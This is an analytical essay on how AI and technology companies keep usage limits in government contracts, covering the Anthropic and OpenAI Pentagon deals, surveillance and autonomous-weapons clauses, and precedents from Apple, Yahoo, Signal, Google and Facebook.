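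"No mass surveillance of Americans" has no obvious threshold, although it is easy to remember and looks like an all-or-nothing rule. Asking a model to track a whole city is mass surveillance, while summarizing one suspect's phone records is not. Between those cases, an agency might add the suspect's contacts, then their contacts, then everyone who attended the same protest. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because an officer might approve each strike, approve a list of strikes, or only have ten seconds to object.

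Schelling pointed out that a party facing an all-or-nothing response can proceed by steps too small to provoke it. The lab in the worked example gets 40 from a restricted deal and 10 from an unrestricted one. Suppose the government moves from the restricted deal to the unrestricted one in ten steps, each lowering the lab's payoff by 3, and the lab's only remedy is to end the contract and get 0. The lab has 37 after the first step and 10 after the last, so it never gains by leaving. Its breaking cost will not stop the government's gradual advance unless the lab's audiences can agree on which step broke the promise.

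Schelling suggested making the response gradual too. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds is hard to believe, but a threat to cut the aid slightly after each misuse is believable. A software supplier could similarly suspend one service or one office's access, if it had the technical means and knew about the misuse.

### Three ways to write the same limit

A supplier can name a prohibited use in its own terms, as Anthropic did. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls such negotiated restrictions "basic procurement law". A supplier can instead accept an all-lawful-uses clause and add references to the laws that already restrict the use, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Or it can prohibit the use but offer to approve exceptions case by case. According to Under Secretary Michael, Anthropic suggested this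 at the meeting on 4 December 2025.

| | Named prohibition | Reference to existing law | Exceptions with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reading counts | both parties', and a court's if they disagree | the government's, at least at first | the supplier's |
| What can loosen the limit | a new agreement | a new law, policy or legal opinion | a single approval |
| What a government may dislike | the supplier adds to the law | very little | officers must ask a company for permission |

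In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) thought the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches was who had the authority to interpret the limits. The department's complaint about a veto fits a dispute over that authority better than a dispute over which uses to limit, since both companies objected to much the same uses.

An approval role is the easiest of the three to describe as a veto, especially if an officer has to tell the company something about the operation to get an answer. But it would probably be a weak limit, because an executive would find it very hard to refuse with soldiers in danger and minutes to decide, and each approval would set a precedent for the next. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but it risked making the company look more intrusive and weakening its red line.

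Withdrawing the offer might not have ended the complaint, because Michael, in his memo, treated any contract term stricter than the law as a veto. A supplier can at least settle exceptions by category in advance. Anthropic had already done this for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so officers didn't need to call anyone about those uses.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, lists the company's three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also quotes part of the contract.

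The quoted text lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control, and no law or regulation required it, this restriction would no longer apply. On surveillance, the text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws and directives.

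Many lawyers thought that these terms added little to an ordinary all-lawful-uses clause. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who said that the only real restriction beyond the law was the department's own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called the additional language "window dressing". A State Department official also wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

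The most specific objection concerned data that agencies buy. Samir Jain of CDT, the civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that current law does not prohibit such purchases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that the contract mentioned only "private information", so it did not protect location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. Amodei himself had used such purchases as an example of how the law had fallen behind.

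After the public backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

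The amendment seems to be a real concession. If the law allows agencies to buy the data and track people with it, a promise not to do so goes beyond the law. The department had insisted for months that no supplier could demand such a promise. But how hard it is to concede a limit depends partly on whose words it is in. The text presents this limit as the department's own understanding, so accepting it looked much less like yielding. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

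Tillipman identified two weaknesses in the new wording. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws," could be read as a condition on the ban, in which case the government's view of the law would decide how much the ban covers. The word "intentionally" may also exclude from the ban any information about Americans that the model produces during another task. If an analyst asks the model to find unusual payments to a foreign company and it returns profiles of 5,000 Americans, the published text does not settle whether that is domestic surveillance. The amendment did not change the clause on weapons.

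### When "lawful" changes

OpenAI said its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, confirmed that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld argued that the published text does not achieve this. Parties can fix the law as of a certain date with a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, but OpenAI published no such clause. The text does cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date (January 2023), but only when describing what the directive requires.

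The best precedent for holding the government to a contract after the law changes is the 1996 Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar*. Savings institutions had taken over failing competitors in return for favourable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. Their contracts required them to comply with new regulations as well as old ones, but they could still seek damages for the broken promise. Damages are a reasonable remedy for lost money, but they are not much use to a company that objects to surveillance.

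Another of their cases fits less well. In 1911 the Court let a railroad stop honouring free lifetime passes because Congress had since banned free passes. That law prohibited what the contract required, whereas OpenAI's problem would be a new law or policy that permits more than the old one. A company can hold its customer to terms stricter than the law if the contract clearly contains them. The law therefore does not rule out OpenAI's interpretation, but at least the published part of the contract needed better drafting to support it.

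Officials can also reinterpret a law without changing it. In 2006 a secret US court accepted the government's argument that a statute about records "relevant" to terrorism investigations let it collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. The public learned of the collection in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it. A supplier bound by an all-lawful-uses clause would have had little basis to object during those years, even if it had known what the government was doing.

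### What outsiders can check

The public has still not seen the full contract. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". A lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of the department's agreements with four AI companies, The Intercept reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February.

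The same lawsuit produced the document requesting models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that it was the signed contract, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the language. The department promised to provide the correct version later. Even a news organization that sued could not establish what the parties had signed, so OpenAI's customers have little chance of doing so.

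Someone who knew the terms would still need to know how the department uses the model to tell whether a line had been crossed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see this directly. The Intercept reports that Amodei, when asked, did not know whether the US military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Using a model to help plan a strike would not by itself cross Anthropic's red line if people made the decisions, but a company would struggle to tell whether a human was in control if it didn't know whether its model was involved.

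Anthropic's evidence that it could neither see into nor control deployed models helped it answer the charge of sabotage. The evidence also implies that the department could have crossed either line without Anthropic noticing, though nothing in the record suggests it did.

### How Microsoft found out

A supplier may learn of a breach from the press, as in Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence.

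Microsoft's terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May it announced that a review had found no evidence of Israel using its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's article, it ordered a second review. The investigators examined Microsoft's business records, not the unit's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy.

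On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the article. Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued its other work for the Israeli military. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not get itself. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

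Journalists and their sources discovered the use about three years after it began, even though the recordings were on Microsoft's own servers. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, hosting the service let it compare the article with its billing records and switch off particular services, which is close to the gradual response that Schelling recommended. Anthropic could have done neither on the department's classified systems. Sources there would also risk prison by talking to reporters, so a company can't count on a leak.

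Microsoft also had much less to fear from its customer. Israel could buy cloud storage from another company, but it could not threaten Microsoft's business with every American defence contractor.

### What termination is worth

OpenAI said that it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract". In the worked example, the government gets 70 if it signs the restricted deal and keeps its word. If it signs and then secretly uses the model without restriction, it gets 100 if the lab never finds out and 50 if the lab finds out and withdraws. The government therefore does better on average by cheating unless the chance of discovery followed by withdrawal is at least 60 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, cheating gets it 95 on average. These figures leave out any damage to the government's reputation and any reluctance officials may have to break an agreement.

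Dependence on the model should make termination a stronger threat. If losing the model during a war would leave the government with a payoff of 20 instead of 50, the required chance falls from 60 to 37.5 percent. But dependence also gives the government more reason to stop the supplier from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

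The law may not allow a supplier to leave a contract quickly. Under the usual federal contracting rules, a supplier in a dispute generally has to keep working and seek money afterwards, which can take months or years. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible contract in which a supplier has only the exit rights it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another company's software, some of those rights may be in a separate contract with that company. A supplier that terminates over vague wording also risks a court deciding there was no breach.

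### Technical limits and audits

OpenAI responds to these problems by relying less on termination. It runs the model in the cloud with what it calls a safety stack, software around the model that includes classifiers to detect prohibited uses. It says it can update these classifiers and independently verify that nobody has crossed its red lines. It also plans to have employees with security clearances "in the loop", and the February amendment allows its engineers to work at combatant commands.

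If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI could stop a prohibited use when it is attempted instead of objecting a year later. Tillipman (2026) suggested in another article that the arrangements might restrict the department more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. That is awkward for the department, which had accused Anthropic of seeking the power to interrupt its operations and then accepted a supplier that says it controls its own safeguards. It is also unclear which side would prevail if the classifiers blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January memorandum favoured models without such constraints, and Altman told his staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

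He also told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions". Employees with clearances might notice a breach, but they could not lawfully tell customers or the press about classified work. The company could therefore tolerate a breach it knew about at almost no audience cost.

An independent auditor with a security clearance could reduce this problem by reporting to both sides, and perhaps to Congress, only on whether the department had kept to the agreed limits. The department might still see an audit as a supplier checking up on commanders. But it already tests each new Claude model before use, and after the dispute began it audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes. Describing an audit of its own use as part of these inspections might make the idea easier to accept.

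The parties could also choose limits that are easier to check. OpenAI will not install its models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one on a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, but a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in the cloud. The exclusion of the NSA is similarly crude, because other parts of the department could also monitor Americans. Both rules resemble Schelling's suggestion of penalizing the carrying of weapons. A supplier can check which agencies have accounts and where its model is running much more easily than it can check what an analyst intended.

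## Refusals to unlock devices or hand over data

Governments pressed technology companies to drop their own limits long before they began buying language models. Many of those disputes were over users' data. In these, the state was not a customer, and it did not need the company's agreement if a judge or minister could order the company to help. The red lines also differed slightly from Anthropic's, because the companies were refusing to build a tool or hand over information, while Anthropic was restricting how a buyer could use its product.

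The possibility of compulsion changes the worked example. Suppose the government knows that the lab will never consent to unrestricted use, but thinks a court will order it to with probability r. If the court refuses, the two sides end with no deal. Going to court then gives the government, on average,

100r + 50(1 − r) = 50 + 50r.

If r is above 0.4, this is more than the 70 it gets by yielding. A government that expects a better than 40% chance of winning in court therefore has little reason to bargain, however much the company would suffer from breaking its word. A company that fights and loses can also tell its customers that it had no choice, which probably makes complying less damaging.

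### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized the iPhone of one attacker, Syed Rizwan Farook, but could not unlock it. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and made users wait after failed attempts, so investigators could not safely try every combination. On 16 February 2016, Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance", including disabling the erase function, as DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016) reported. She issued the order before hearing from Apple.

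Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused to comply with the court order in an open letter dated the same day, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). Apple had already given the FBI the data it held and made engineers available to advise the bureau. But the FBI now wanted a new version of the iPhone's operating system without several of its security features, which Cook called "something we consider too dangerous to create". He argued that the software could unlock any iPhone in someone's possession. He also objected to the order's legal basis, the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. He said that if the law could force Apple to write this software, the government could later demand software to intercept messages or switch on a phone's camera.

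The letter made retreat much harder. If Apple had then written the software, it would have been making what its chief executive, Tim Cook, had just described to customers as a master key. Employees were watching too, and six days later Cook thanked them for their support in an email that Sainz (2016) shared in *Tim Cook emails Apple employees*. But compliance would have harmed Apple even without the letter, because other prosecutors had locked phones and would have asked for the same help. That harm came from the demand itself, so it was not part of Apple's breaking cost.

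The government had a better alternative to Apple's help than its lawyers knew. On 21 March, shortly before a hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had demonstrated a possible way into the phone, and asked for a postponement. A week later they reported that the FBI had opened the phone and no longer needed Apple, so the judge never ruled on Apple's objections.

Two years later, DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. It found that the FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress truthfully that the bureau could not open the phone, but that the FBI had not tried every other means. The unit responsible for the phone had asked its partners only what they already had, and had not asked them to check with outside vendors. The head of another unit, which worked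 on national security cases, believed a longstanding policy kept his classified techniques out of criminal cases. He began contacting vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, although he knew one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. By his account he asked that vendor to finish the work, and it demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

The FBI disputed part of this, saying the vendor had reported doing the work on its own initiative. The inspector general noted that testimony from two other officials supported the unit head.

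One of those officials, the head of the unit responsible for the phone, admitted that he was frustrated because the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and that he had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Amy Hess, a senior FBI executive, had worried that the unit head knew of a way into the phone and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. She called the phone the "poster child" for the wider problem of encrypted evidence. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had concealed an existing capability. The digital rights group EFF nevertheless thought the findings supported its suspicion that the FBI had cared more about a precedent than about this phone. The findings are good evidence that this was true of one official. It is less clearly true of the whole bureau, which used the vendor's method and ended the case, although prosecutors could hardly have kept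 telling a judge that they needed Apple. The phone turned out to hold only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

Apple kept to its red line and never wrote the software, but the FBI did not yield. The unit head's calls to vendors seem to have begun before the court order and Cook's letter, so the letter is unlikely to have prompted them. Contesting the order gained Apple about five weeks, and the vendor finished its work in that time. If the vendor had needed until the summer, a judge would probably have ruled first, and nobody knows whether Apple would have obeyed a final order. Apple would have behaved the same way up to 21 March whether it planned to resist to the end or to give way after losing in court, so officials who dealt with it later learned little about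 how firmly it was committed.

The government could not be confident of winning, either. At the end of February, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple under the same law to help unlock an iPhone in a drug case. The government appealed, then dropped its request in April when someone provided the passcode, the second time in a month that it had found another way into a phone.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

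In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor certain customers without individual warrants. The government relied on the Protect America Act, passed that August, which covered surveillance of people reasonably believed to be outside the United States. Yahoo thought the orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, and challenged them before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court found the orders lawful and told Yahoo to comply, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

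According to Talking Points Memo's *Yahoo*, the government argued in a brief signed by Attorney General Michael Mukasey that the court had erred by permitting Yahoo's challenge. In 2008, the government also threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 for each day it failed to comply. Yahoo lost its appeal on 22 August. The appeals court published an edited opinion in January 2009 without naming the company.

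Because the case was secret, Yahoo had almost no audience cost to weigh against the fine. Customers could not punish it for retreating from a position they had never heard of, or support it while it resisted. Yahoo also risked customers later learning that it had cooperated but not that it had resisted. This more or less happened in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, named Yahoo among the companies that supplied data to a surveillance programme called PRISM.

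Yahoo then asked for the records of its case to be made public, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014). The government released many of them on 11 September 2014, six years after Yahoo had lost, and the company could finally claim some credit for resisting. Its general counsel, Ron Bell, said the papers underscored "how we had to fight every step of the way", according to Lever's *US threatened Yahoo with huge fine over surveillance* (2014).

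Other companies heard about the case much sooner. With the court's permission, the government showed them documents from the case to persuade them to hand over their own customers' data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A government may therefore not need to punish a company publicly to deter others, since officials can privately inform the companies likely to resist while customers and voters remain unaware.

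### Why the two American cases are a poor test of publicity

Apple refused publicly and did not have to comply, while Yahoo fought in secret and lost. This comparison does not establish that publicity made the difference, because the cases involved different laws and the government had different alternatives in each.

Congress had passed the Protect America Act to let officials direct communications companies to help with this kind of surveillance. Yahoo therefore had to persuade judges that the law, or the way the government used it, was unconstitutional. Apple could argue that Congress had never authorized the order it faced, an argument that is usually easier to win. The demands also differed, because Yahoo already had access to its customers' messages, while Apple would have had to write new software.

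The FBI also found an outside vendor that could open Farook's phone. No such vendor appears in the published accounts of Yahoo's case, but the government hardly needed one, because it had a favourable statute and a court that could enforce it. In the notation above, r was high for Yahoo and uncertain for Apple. If the vendor had failed and Apple had lost its appeals, the two cases might have ended similarly.

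A public fight might still have helped Yahoo outside the courtroom. The Protect America Act was temporary, and Congress was debating its replacement in the first half of 2008. A large email company's objections, and the fine it faced for making them, would have been relevant to that debate, but the public knew of neither. Cook, by contrast, publicly asked for Congress rather than a court to decide the question. The two cases suggest that secrecy deprives a company of its audiences and of any hope of changing the law. They are much weaker evidence that publicity can defeat a demand that the law clearly supports.

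### Apple and the United Kingdom

Apple's later dispute with the British government was partly secret. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a valid warrant. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, issued Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Recipients must not reveal that they have received one.

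| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | the Home Office reportedly gives Apple a notice |
| February 2025 | the Washington Post reports it; Apple stops offering the feature to new users in Britain |
| April 2025 | a tribunal reveals that Apple is challenging the government |
| August 2025 | a US official announces that Britain has agreed to drop the demand |
| September 2025 | the Home Office reportedly issues a new order |
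| July 2026 | Apple brings a second legal claim |
| 19 November 2026 | the tribunal confirms that Apple has received a notice |

FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) describes the original demand as a blanket order covering the feature's users worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* refers to a court filing according to which the government could have accessed iCloud customers' data anywhere in the world. The parties drew up that filing on assumed facts because the government would not confirm the real ones.

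Apple could not publish another letter like Cook's. On a support page, it announced that it could "no longer offer" the feature to new British users and wrote that it was deeply disappointed, but it did not say why it had withdrawn the feature. Apple also repeated, as it had many times before, that it had never built a backdoor into any product and "never will". Building one after years of making this promise would have been very damaging to Apple, and customers in every country would have had reason to object.

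But Apple could keep that promise and still withdraw the feature. New users in Britain lost the option of stronger protection for ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups. Apple holds the keys to that data under its standard protection, so investigators can obtain it with a warrant. Apple still could not access fifteen other kinds of data, such as health records and saved passwords, or messages sent over iMessage. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that Apple appeared to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature.

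The wording of Apple's red line made this possible. Apple had ruled out weakening its encryption but had not promised to keep offering its strongest encryption everywhere, so in Britain it never really risked the consequences of breaking its pledge. The government could still get much of what it wanted from future British users without a backdoor. It was less successful with people who had already turned the feature on, because Apple cannot turn it off for them. Apple said these users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the news site MacRumors reported on 19 November 2026 that there was still no deadline for this.

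Withdrawing the feature in one country did not satisfy a demand that covered the rest of the world. The strongest pressure to drop that demand came from Washington. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025, a British official told the Financial Times that the Vice President was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would basically have to back down. In August, Gabbard announced on X that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the court that hears such cases, quoted these statements in its November judgment. It recorded that Apple's first claim had been dismissed because circumstances had changed, which is consistent with Gabbard's announcement.

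If the demand was dropped, Apple's promise was at most an indirect cause. Apple's resistance prolonged the dispute, but the British government also had to consider its relations with the United States, its most important ally, and few companies can count on that kind of diplomatic support. American officials were also protecting Americans. The order the Home Office reportedly issued in September applied only to British users (EFF 2025), and two senior British figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

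The leak to the Washington Post let other governments and civil liberties groups join a dispute that Apple could not lawfully describe. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal in September 2026 that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The government's policy was to "neither confirm nor deny" that any notice existed. This helps in bargaining, because a government that has never admitted making a demand can drop it without admitting defeat. But The Times had reported confirmation from Home Office sources, and the Financial Times had quoted officials. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that, according to the Home Secretary's evidence, an investigation had identified no government source. The tribunal inferred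 instead that the government had authorized the briefings. On 19 November, the tribunal rejected the argument that confirming the notice would damage national security.

A government spokesperson then openly defended the notice, saying that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice only required it to maintain the ability to do so. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Hegseth had made almost the same complaint about "unelected tech executives".

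The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Apple argues that the government cannot use this power to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is not known to have built a backdoor, but new users in Britain still cannot get the protection that Apple offers elsewhere.

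### Signal and the Online Safety Act

Signal, a messaging app run by an American nonprofit, said it would not comply with Britain's Online Safety Bill before the bill became law. The bill would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to scan for images of child sexual abuse. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message, and many experts thought no service could scan such messages without undermining the encryption. In February 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that the company "would absolutely, 100% walk" out of Britain rather than weaken its encryption, according to UKTN's *Signal to exit UK if Online Safety Bill harms encryption* (2023). She repeated in July that Signal would not comply, according to Robison's *Signal president says company will not comply* (2023).

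The threat was easy to believe. Signal's main attraction is privacy, so weakening its encryption would have driven away users everywhere, whether or not Whittaker had promised anything. As a nonprofit, it also had less revenue to lose by leaving. In the terms of the worked example, the unrestricted deal was probably worth less than nothing to Signal even before the threat. Ministers learned from the public threat what Signal would do, but the threat probably had little effect on Signal's decision.

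The government had no good way to replace Signal's cooperation. Ofcom could not easily make a foreign nonprofit redesign its app, and if Signal left the UK, the messages of people who still managed to use it would be no easier to scan. But the government could keep the power and decide later whether to use it.

In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where scanning was "technically feasible" and the technology had been accredited. Whittaker called this "a victory, not a defeat", but said it was not the final win. Context reported that the technology minister, Michelle Donelan, denied that the government had watered down the bill. The power stayed in the Act, and each side could tell its supporters that it had kept its position.

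A spoken assurance of this kind is easy for ministers to give because they do not have to amend anything, but it is worth less to the company for the same reason. The statement did not settle who would decide what is feasible, or what would happen if scanning technology improved. The Act also provides for a notice that requires a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains, so the lack of a working scanner today does not rule out that kind of demand. Whittaker seems to have understood the limits of the assurance, because she repeated the threat to leave after the minister gave it.

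Ofcom has moved slowly since then. In February 2026 it reported that it had issued no notices and that the system was not yet operating, because the government had not approved minimum accuracy standards for the technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. Ofcom published its guidance and advised ministers on those standards in May. In June, Griffiths (2026), writing for Ofcom, listed accreditation among the functions the regulator was still setting up.

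Signal's threat to leave may have helped bring about this delay, as may a similar threat from WhatsApp, which had far more British users. The technical objections to scanning may also have contributed, and their merit did not depend on either threat. If scanning cannot be done safely, ministers gave up very little by promising not to order it. Signal has kept its encryption and its British users, but its red line has not really been tested, because Ofcom has not yet ordered it to do anything it refuses to do.

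## Threats to withdraw a service from a country

Signal never had to carry out its threat to leave Britain. Google, Meta and X each kept refusing until a country lost all or part of a service. Like Apple, these companies were resisting demands placed on them. A threat to withdraw a service sways a government only if the government believes the company will leave and cares about losing the service.

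| | Google in China, 2010 | Facebook in Australia, 2021 | Meta in Canada, from 2023 | X in Brazil, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | censor search results | pay news publishers, at an arbitrator's price if talks fail | pay news publishers under a similar law | block accounts and name a legal representative |
| Publicity | company blog post | blog post about six months before the block | public threat before the law passed | the owner's posts attacking a judge |
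| Cost of retreat | appearing to accept censorship and spying on dissidents | payments with no clear limit, and similar laws elsewhere | the same | the owner's reputation as an opponent of censorship |
| State's alternative | Baidu, a Chinese rival | other routes to news, none with Facebook's reach | the same, plus money from Google | keep X blocked while users move to rivals |
| Outcome | Google moved its search engine to Hong Kong; censorship continued | law amended and block lifted within days | news still blocked in late 2026 | X complied within weeks |

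### Google and China

Google launched a censored search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. It argued that the benefits to Chinese users outweighed its "discomfort in agreeing to censor some results", but warned that it might reconsider. Four years later it discovered a cyberattack from China on itself and more than twenty other American companies. It also found signs that outsiders were reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. On 12 January 2010 Google (2010) announced that it was "no longer willing to continue censoring" its Chinese results.

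The announcement left some room for a deal. *Google and China* (2010) quotes the company's plan to spend a few weeks discussing with the government how it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, "if at all". But in a statement printed in full in the Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010), its chief legal officer, David Drummond, also accepted that Google might have to close the site and its Chinese offices. Because Google had linked censorship to spying on dissidents, it could hardly resume censoring results without seeming to tolerate both.

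Google had little current business to lose. Analysts put China at only 1 or 2 percent of its revenue, although the country already had the most internet users in the world and the future market was worth far more. The Chinese government had even less reason to give way. Baidu, which censored its results as the law required, handled well over half of Chinese searches, and Google handled about a third. To the government, an unfiltered search engine was probably worse than none. If so, in the terms of the worked example, it preferred no deal to a restricted deal, and a threat to leave could not have won Google a restricted deal.

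On 22 March 2010 Google began sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, citing the attacks and a year of tightening limits on speech (Google, 2010). The Wall Street Journal wrote that Google had "made good on its threat" but would keep its other services in China (reposted in China Digital Times, *Google Stops Censoring in China (Updated)*, 2010). A Chinese official called the move "totally wrong". People on the mainland gained little, because the government's filters still blocked sensitive results from Hong Kong.

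Google then made a small concession. Officials objected to the automatic redirection when its operating licence came up for renewal that summer, so Google replaced it with a page where users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site. The government renewed the licence in July. Google's share of Chinese searches fell to about a fifth by the end of 2010 and to a few percent within several years. In 2014 China blocked nearly all of Google's services. Google had kept its promise to stop censoring, but the Chinese government did not change its demands.

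### Facebook and the Australian news code

Australia's 2021 dispute with Facebook (now Meta) was over payments to news publishers. The government planned a mandatory bargaining code that would make large platforms negotiate these payments with the publishers. If talks failed, each side would name a price and an arbitrator would pick one of the two.

Easton (2020), the head of Facebook's Australian business, wrote in *An Update About Changes to Facebook’s Services in Australia* that the company would "reluctantly" stop people in Australia from sharing news on Facebook if the draft became law. He called this the company's last choice. Facebook carried out the threat in February 2021, hours after the lower house passed the bill. Australians could no longer see or share any news on Facebook, and people in other countries could no longer share news from Australian publishers.

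When Facebook blocked news in Australia, it kept everything else running, including its advertising. In his post about the block, *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*, Easton (2021) wrote that news made up less than 4 percent of what people saw in their feeds. He also estimated that Facebook had sent Australian publishers 5.1 billion free visits in a year, worth A$407 million, or about 8 cents each. Facebook was arguing that publishers owed it more than it owed them, so it had an interest in a high estimate. But publishers certainly valued the visits, so the block hurt the businesses that the law was supposed to help and left most of Facebook's own business unaffected.

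The block also removed pages unrelated to news, including those of health and emergency services, in the week that Australia began vaccinating people against COVID-19. In *The Real Story of What Happened With News on Facebook in Australia*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs wrote that the company had to act before the law took effect and had "erred on the side of over-enforcement". Whistleblowers later disputed this, saying that people who worked on the project clearly understood it as a negotiating tactic, according to Whistleblower Network News. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives knew the method would probably hit government pages. Facebook blamed a technical error and called any other suggestion "categorically and obviously false". Whatever Facebook intended, the loss of these pages made the block much harder for the government to tolerate.

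Five days after the block began, the government announced a settlement. The Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) describes four changes. The Treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before subjecting it to the code. Platforms could pay different publishers different amounts without breaking the rule against discrimination. Mediation of up to two months would come before any arbitration. The government also confirmed in the bill's explanatory memorandum that the code would apply only to platforms that carried news.

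Facebook agreed in return to restore news and negotiate with publishers in good faith. In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, described the amendments as clarifications and stressed that the code was still mandatory and still ended in arbitration. Facebook's vice president for news partnerships, Campbell Brown, instead emphasized in a statement McGuirk quoted that Facebook would keep the ability to decide whether news appeared, so that it "won't automatically be subject to a forced negotiation".

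In an internal email, Brown wrote that Facebook had "landed exactly where we wanted". *How Meta Extorted Australia* (2022), a report by the advocacy groups Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab and Reset Australia, published the email and argued that the changes made it very unlikely that a Treasurer would ever apply the code to a large platform. No Treasurer had done so by May 2022. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator when it designed the code, thought the changes were minor and said that one merely tidied up a definition.

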